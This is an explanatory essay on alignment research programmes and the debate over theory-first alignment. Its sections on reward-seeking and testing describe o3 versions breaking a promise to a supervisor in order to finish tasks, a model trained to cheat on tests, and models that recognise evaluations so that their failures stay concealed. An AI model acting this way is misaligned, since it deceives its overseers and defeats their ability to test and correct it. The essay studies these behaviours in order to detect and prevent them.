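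On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations. They did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as 10,000 samples would take, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 30%.

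These are operation counts. In running time, the algorithm was often slower than sampling because ARC had not optimized it for the hardware. ARC also trained a small network to imitate another by minimizing the estimate directly, and this worked no better than ordinary training. A larger limitation is that these results are for networks with random weights, which nobody deploys. Training creates specific dependencies between units, and a method that starts from a Gaussian will miss the most important ones. ARC hopes to update a list of these dependencies at each training step, and expects this to be much harder than the random case. No developer appears to have used the estimates on a real model. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve the algorithm, again on random networks.

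### Debate as a way to judge answers

Christiano also helped start a programme that borrows from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two copies of a model to argue for opposing answers, with a human judge rewarding the winner. Suppose the debaters disagree about the outcome of a calculation with a million steps. Each can state the halfway result, and they then move to the half they disagree about and repeat. After 20 rounds the disagreement is narrowed to one step, which the judge can check.

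The theorem extends this idea to a judge who has time only for short calculations. Working alone, this judge can settle only problems in the class P, but with two perfect debaters the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. That class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is far larger than P. The implication for developers is that they should reward a model for winning a debate about an answer when people can't judge the answer themselves.

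In the 2018 test, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It got 59.4% right when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters picked them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models, using questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more kinds of question, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a single model argued for an assigned answer. They also did better with debate than when answering alone, but mostly where the debaters had text that the judge couldn't see. Results on other tasks were mixed, which is awkward for the programme because future judges will more often be limited by their ability than by missing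 text.

Experiments with human debaters had already shown a weakness in the theory. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into, say, 1,000 plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step, and checking a step at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited ability.

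Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered with prover-estimator debate in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability. The prover must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. The estimator never has to locate the error. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a probability of 99.9%, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. The prover can win the exchange only if it knows more about some step than the estimator does.

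The guarantee holds only if the honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose overall probability barely changes when the estimates for its steps change slightly. If the estimator's figure had been 99.99% instead, the chance for the whole argument would be 90%, so this argument is too sensitive to tiny errors to settle anything. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

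Irving has since become chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has made debate part of its research. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda for outside scientists, points out two further gaps in the proofs. They describe an equilibrium, so they apply only if training gets close enough to one. They also guarantee honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, which isn't enough where one error could do great harm. Published recipes for leading models don't seem to include debate training.

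### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, like neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. It measures how much room there is around a solution. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

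$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is $w^2$, the weight can stray by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If it is $w^4$, the weight can stray by $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is much farther, and $\lambda = 1/4$. An ordinary statistical model has $\lambda$ equal to half its number of weights, and a neural network usually has far less. Unlike the sharpness measures that Dinh and colleagues criticized, $\lambda$ doesn't change under a smooth rescaling of the weights.

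Watanabe proved that with $n$ training examples the posterior favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is the region's best loss per example. Compare two regions, one with a loss lower by 0.001 and a learning coefficient higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the better fit is worth 1 and the extra complexity costs about 35, so the posterior sits almost entirely in the simpler region. With 100,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 and the complexity costs 58, and the posterior has moved. The theory therefore predicts abrupt changes in what a Bayesian learner believes as data accumulate. Its advocates would like developers to measure $\lambda$ during training and watch for such changes, in case one of them marks the arrival of a dangerous tendency.

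Developers train by gradient descent, however, which follows one path through the weights and may not end where the posterior is concentrated. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient, an estimate of $\lambda$ around the weights that training has reached. To compute it, they add noise to the weights, let them drift nearby, and record how much the loss rises. The estimates agreed with exact values in linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues then tracked the coefficient through the training of a language model with about three million weights. It rose and levelled off in stages that coincided with changes in what the model could do, such as learning common word pairs and, later, continuing a pattern from earlier in the text.

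The coefficient therefore tracks something real in small networks. But the experiments don't show that the theorem applies to gradient descent, because they vary training time, while the theorem varies the amount of data. AISI lists as an open question whether the coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty. No developer is known to have changed a training run because of the coefficient.

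### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Liu and colleagues explained scaling laws using crowded representations, an idea first proposed to explain why networks are hard to interpret. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and demonstrated it in toy networks like the one Liu and colleagues later used. When each feature was rarely active, a network with two dimensions stored five features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring features interfere only when they are active together, which seldom happens.

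If this is how real models work, a developer should be able to unpack the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that turns a model's internal signal $x$ into a much longer list $f$ and then rebuilds the signal:

$$f = \max(W_1x + b_1,\,0), \qquad \hat x = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training minimizes $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in $f$, so only a few are active at once. In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4, but the reconstruction lost enough information that replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

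Sparse autoencoders performed disappointingly against simpler methods in 2025. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used the features to build classifiers for 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simple methods applied to the model's raw activations. In a test by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, prompting steered a model's behaviour better than the features did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a simple linear classifier detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on the features, and announced in March that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. As a control, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Their features scored about as well on a standard measure of interpretability as those from trained models, so a good score is weak evidence that the model learned those features.

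Unlike the four programmes above, sparse autoencoders have still been used in practice. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, teams looked for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, and some used the autoencoders' features to find it. Later that year, Anthropic used such features in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for what had changed inside the model during training. Features related to recognizing fake or suspicious scenarios had grown stronger, and when the auditors suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more in some tests. "Prompted" fits this case because the superposition hypothesis led to the tool, but the tool is useful for exploring a model whether or not it has recovered the model's true features.

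### When does training favour reward-seeking?

The newest programme studies the reinforcement learning that developers already use. A model can earn high rewards by doing what its developer intended, or by working out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward. Researchers call the second strategy reward-seeking. It may look identical to intended behaviour until the grader makes a mistake or is absent.

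*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* puts the basic argument in words: training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training rewards, starting from how likely the pattern was beforehand. Two groups gave this idea a mathematical form in late 2026. The simpler version is by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Give each output a score $s$ for some trait, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ is 1, so the average trait level $T$ changes by

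$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

If half of a model's answers show a trait and an update makes those answers 10% more likely, the share with the trait rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not the trait helped earn the reward. Evolutionary biologists know this effect as part of the Price equation.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion weights that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on the right answer. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The equation accounted closely for the change, which is expected because it is an identity and calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update. The equation helps a developer see which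 unrewarded traits are spreading, but can't by itself forecast which ones will.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The method separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* illustrates why. A skill specific to one environment improves mainly when the model trains there, while the habit of thinking about the grader can improve in every environment. Adding environments therefore makes this habit grow faster relative to each local skill. In the toy model, even a habit that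 starts out very rare overtakes the local skills if there are enough environments. The prediction depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage to begin with and carrying over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

Developers would be uncomfortable following this advice, because varied training is also the usual way to fix a model that has learned a narrow shortcut.

The best evidence on real models is an experiment from July. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Stating this in the prompt would have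 been unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading the ones about completion, so those documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader valued honesty did change its behaviour. On questions of coding style, the models also became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or leadership, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

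Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a different model that Redwood had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted 86 percentage points toward the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that a second model with a weaker tendency to cheat shifted far less, as it should if the method measures what it is meant to.

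The experiment is consistent with the framework but doesn't test its main prediction. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one training run, whereas the framework concerns how varied the training is when its amount is fixed. A direct test would train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on few kinds of environment and the other on many, and then measure both with the invented documents. The effect may also not be general. In December 2026, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 had been through DPO before reinforcement learning and probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, and either difference could explain the result.

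One related change in practice is documented in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, partly to study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo lists the July experiment among the work that the pilot builds on. The experiment's measurement influenced the pilot, but there is no sign yet that the theory has led any developer to change its mix of training environments.

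### Who supports the work in 2026

Some of this work now has public funding. AISI's Alignment Project, which awards grants to outside researchers, opened in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. AISI argues that without a theory of training, developers are "essentially building AGI through trial-and-error". The project's learning-theory agenda covers which choices of optimizer and architecture make a model more likely to deceive, how fast later fine-tuning erodes safety training, and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to honesty. It also covers why batch normalization works and why some learning-rate schedules work better than others.

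ARC is expanding too. In *returning to arc*, its new executive director calls the research an ambitious bet and expects the organization to grow rapidly. Timaeus, a nonprofit, works on singular learning theory. Apollo Research became known for testing finished models for signs of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, predicting whether future models will scheme now takes priority over testing current ones.

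## Whether the deep learning record counts against theory-first alignment

Some alignment researchers think the history of deep learning is a reason to expect little from this work. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that even theorists in training admit that theory has not yet created "action-relevant insights" about deep learning. The same year, Beren Millidge made a broader case from the history of science. Together, their arguments come to this:

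1. In deep learning, mathematical theory has seldom told developers what to build. Progress came from picking a measurable goal and trying many things.
2. In most other sciences, people who reasoned without a steady supply of new evidence made little progress.
3. The systems that alignment researchers want to make safe are deep learning systems, so the same kind of research should work on them.
4. Research that starts from theory will therefore probably not make them safe, and most of the effort should go into experiments.

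Hendrycks and Woodside's main example is computer vision. In the 1980s and 1990s, many able researchers treated it as applied mathematics and spent years on subproblems that later image classifiers never had to solve. Hendrycks and Woodside add that nobody can fully explain many deep learning methods even after they succeed, and they argue that predicting which methods will succeed is harder still.

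Millidge explains that pure reasoning goes wrong because every argument has many possible next steps, and without evidence nothing corrects a bad one. If each step is 95% likely to be right, a 20-step argument is sound only 36% of the time. An experiment every few steps would catch many of the errors. Millidge could name only one clear case of a major advance from reasoning alone, Einstein's relativity, and doubted that special relativity counted. Millidge still wants theory, because only with a general theory can researchers apply lessons from today's models to stronger ones.

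Theory has produced some things developers can act on, including μTransfer, which appeared the same year, and DPO, which appeared a year later, so the claim that it has produced nothing of the kind is too strong. The milder claim in the list, that developers have seldom learned from theory what to build, is much easier to defend. It is harder to say whether the same will be true of alignment.

### When the first attempt has to work

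One commenter answered Hendrycks and Woodside that if trial and error can never make AI safe, its success at making AI capable is irrelevant. Woodside agreed that this follows, but thought trial and error might be enough and that the shortage of usable theory in deep learning is a strong reason to expect a shortage in safety too. The track record can't settle this, because nobody has yet had to align a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

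Nate Soares of MIRI, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), gives a reason to think that experiments won't be enough. Researchers can test a model while it has no real opportunity to betray them, but eventually somebody will rely on it for something important, which gives it that opportunity. This is the most important difference from the laboratory, and a failure could be too severe to learn from, so some part of the design has to work on the first high-stakes attempt. Soares also expects regulators to struggle without a mature science of AI, because each company will offer its own reassuring evidence and nobody will be able to tell which plans are sound.

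*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* draws the opposite conclusion from LeCun's example. Inventors could tolerate mistakes with steam engines because a failure usually broke the machine and at worst killed the driver. If every mistake had been fatal to the inventor, someone who had never heard of brakes would probably not have got a steam-powered vehicle right. James Watt greatly improved the steam engine in the 1760s, and Sadi Carnot began to explain its limits about half a century later. Millidge concedes that a 50-year wait between the first superintelligent systems and a theory of them would probably be disastrous.

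Soares also argues that new theories tend to fail when conditions change, so his position is not a simple defence of theory. Newtonian mechanics made superb predictions, with only a few small anomalies such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, but an engineer who relied on it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The same theory is good enough for putting a satellite into orbit, and Soares similarly suggests asking a powerful AI for the most modest task that would help. He would prefer, however, that the world stop building such systems and look for another route.

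*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* criticizes experimenters and theorists alike for fitting their solutions to a world that lacks the critical feedback and then hoping the solutions will generalize. The essay recommends making each step much smaller. One of Soares's commenters proposed doing this by testing a powerful model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that has been proved secure. That would make the step smaller, but people would still have to act on what the model produced.

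### Sciences that began with concepts

Commenters on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) listed cases in which concepts came before experiments. Alan Turing worked out what a universal computer could do before anyone had built one. Theorists developed much of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that genetic material must be an "aperiodic crystal", an orderly structure that doesn't simply repeat, before biologists discovered the structure of DNA.

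A critic objected that people remember the rare piece of mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The reply was that people forget most experiments too, and that a few successes of this size could justify many failures. That seems right to the extent that a low success rate alone doesn't show that an approach is a bad bet.

These successes are less like deep learning than they first appear. Turing defined the machine, and engineers then built computers to match the definition. Theorists of quantum computing started from quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested for decades. Developers write a network's code, but nobody specifies the procedure that the trained network follows, which depends on its data. Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the failure of most attempts at prediction to complexity, as Simon and colleagues do. Concept-first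 research has better prospects with the parts of a system that people do specify, such as the rules of a debate.

The Wright brothers are a closer comparison. A commenter on Soares's essay cited them to argue against solving control before capability. The brothers started from the published aerodynamics, found that much of it was wrong, and took their own measurements. According to the commenter, they solved steering only once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

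### Did theory lose because experiments were cheap?

Some theories in deep learning were wrong, such as the covariate shift explanation of batch normalization. Often the mathematics was right but described conditions that developers didn't face. AMSGrad prevents a failure that rarely occurs, and the fixed-kernel theory describes networks that don't learn features. Those theories would have been just as unhelpful if experiments had been expensive.

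Still, researchers could run experiments quickly, so they didn't have to wait for a better theory. Shazeer could tell from a few short runs that gating helped. Nguyen adds that scaling reduced the need for explanations, because developers could improve performance fairly predictably with more data and compute.

Theory did somewhat better where full-size experiments were too expensive, and μP is the main example. But developers also dealt with the expense by fitting formulas to small runs, without knowing why the formulas held. Correcting the first formula for dividing compute between model size and data took another large set of experiments, and a developer with only one attempt wouldn't get the chance to make such a correction.

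Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in $N$, a developer needs about $3N$ tests without a failure. For one input in a billion, that means about three billion realistic tests. ARC's estimates would have a large advantage over testing here if they worked on trained networks.

Concealed failures are worse because extra tests may not reveal them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognizes 999 out of 1,000 tests and behaves well in those. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The usual calculation would put the failure rate below 0.03%, when the true rate is more than 30 times higher. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells an analogy by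 AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old who owns a trillion-dollar company must use interviews or work trials to choose an adult to run it. A candidate who planned to steal the money would try hard to do well in both.

Millidge proposed an answer for experimenters in 2022. They can deliberately create the failure in a model too weak to be dangerous, then test whether their methods catch or remove it. UK AISI now asks outside researchers for as varied a set of these "model organisms" as possible, and lists several ways to make them, including prompts, poisoned training data and reinforcement learning. Other experimenters directly study the gap between training and use. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to show traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, to see whether the good behaviour carried over to other kinds of task.

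Researchers have to think of a failure before they can plant it, so a planted failure may differ from one that arises by itself. But a theory of concealment has the same difficulty, since researchers would want to check it on models whose hidden aims they already knew. The case for using theory is clearer for rare failures than for concealed ones.

### A better score and a guarantee

Batch normalization came from a mistaken explanation, but training curves showed that it still made networks train faster. Developers who want performance can therefore keep a method after its theory fails. They can't do this when they want assurance about a situation nobody can test, because the theory is then the only reason to expect the method to work. A method "prompted" by a mistaken theory counts as a success in deep learning, but a safety guarantee that held for a reason other than the one given would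 be hard to trust. In this respect, the deep learning record is more discouraging for alignment theory than it first looks.

On the other hand, deep learning theories had to compete on performance. The commenter who challenged Hendrycks and Woodside expected that a theoretical approach to safety would mean giving up some capability, much as privacy rules deny developers useful data. Developers of ordinary deep learning systems would have rejected a design that performed slightly worse but was far easier to analyse, yet it might be the right choice for a dangerous system. Nobody knows how much performance would have to be sacrificed, though the language models that Lotfi and colleagues restricted lost a lot.

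The same commenter pointed out that researchers regularly work out attacks on image classifiers in theory before trying them on real ones. It is easier for a theorist to show that a safety method can fail than to prove that it can't, because a proof has to cover every case, while showing failure takes a single example, which an experiment can confirm. For example, Reddi and colleagues disproved the convergence theorem for Adam using a loss with only one weight.

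### Proofs that AI systems write

Theory is also getting easier to produce. Jack Clark reports that in 2026 an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008, and the system ran on an Anthropic model that is not public. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that AI could help with alignment in a similar way, because controlling what AI systems want will take significant scientific progress and AI labour could speed this up considerably.

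If a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This is especially useful in alignment, where that model might have aims of its own. A proof checker would also have rejected the faulty proof about Adam, which researchers relied on for several years.

However, a checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Mathematicians had already defined the objects in the quantum conjecture exactly, but "This model will not deceive its users" is not yet a mathematical statement. Somebody has to define deception in terms of the model's weights and outputs before an AI system can try to prove anything about it. If the definition leaves out some kind of deception, the model may still deceive in that way even though the proof is correct. Nguyen notes that formal verification is hard to scale to modern networks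 and mostly works where people can state exactly what counts as correct.

McAllester's generalization bound assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. Even if a computer checked every line of the proof, the bound would give no assurance about how a model behaves on inputs from a different source. According to Nguyen, no generally reliable test exists for detecting such inputs.

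AI systems are making proofs easier to produce, but researchers still have to do the harder work of choosing definitions and checking assumptions against trained models. That work needs experiments, which AI systems are also making easier to run. Proofs may be more useful at first for the software around a model. For example, people write a sandbox's specification themselves, so they can state exactly what it must prevent. A proof that the sandbox meets its specification still wouldn't cover faulty hardware or an employee whom the model persuades to let it out.

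### Five questions for a proposed theory

The general record is a reason for caution about any new alignment theory, but it is weak evidence about a particular one. These questions are more informative:

1. What quantity does the theory predict? A good fit to known results is not enough, as the spoof theory about prime numbers showed.
2. Which choice does it single out? This check is the same as for a training method.
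3. What is the cheapest test that could refute it? The covariate shift explanation survived for three years, although the test that undermined it needed only a small image classifier.
4. Can developers measure its assumptions during training? Kosson and colleagues did this for μP and found that one assumption soon stopped holding.
5. What is left if the assumptions fail? SAM still lowered test error when its bound was vacuous, but a failed safety guarantee might leave nothing.

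The reinforcement learning (RL) dynamics framework does fairly well on the first question. It predicts how common a trait such as reward-seeking becomes during training, and Apollo Research presents such measurements as a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been qualitative. The toy model in *Physics of RL* makes the sharper prediction that, on a log-log plot of the initial probability of reward-seeking against the diversity of training, a nearly straight line separates the runs that reward-seeking comes to dominate from the rest. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate.

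The framework singles out the variety of training environments at a fixed amount of compute. The framework gives a direction for changing that variety, but not the number of environments at which a developer should stop. A test has to measure reward-seeking itself, because variety could remove narrow shortcuts at the same time.

The direct test, which compares training on few and many kinds of environment, could be fairly cheap. A researcher could first give copies of a small open model a weak habit of reward-seeking, at different known rates. The result would count against the prediction if the habit grew no faster with many kinds of environment than with few, even though it earned extra reward and carried over between them. vigji tried to replicate the July experiment during a training course and published the code, so measuring reward-seeking doesn't require a large laboratory.

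The runs might not need to be long either. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al., 2026) used a short early stretch of training to extrapolate the final change in the weights. This made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But the prediction was about reasoning ability, which improves from the start. A habit that is very rare at first might become visible only late in a run, so a short test could miss it.

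Developers can check two of the framework's assumptions during training. They can compare the rewards of answers with and without reward-seeking to see whether it increases reward. They can also train briefly in one environment and look for the habit in others to see whether it transfers, which a commenter on *Physics of RL* identified as the important condition. It is harder to be sure that they can recognize the habit at all. Soubki and colleagues track traits in a model's internal activations as well as in its outputs, which could help if the model hides its reasoning, but a detector built from open examples of reward-seeking might miss hidden ones.

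If the assumptions about advantage and transfer fail, the forecast about variety fails too, but a developer could still use the Price equation to track traits and stop a run that was going wrong. The theorem about debate would be less useful if training missed the equilibrium that its proof assumes, because only experiments could then show whether debate still helps the judge.
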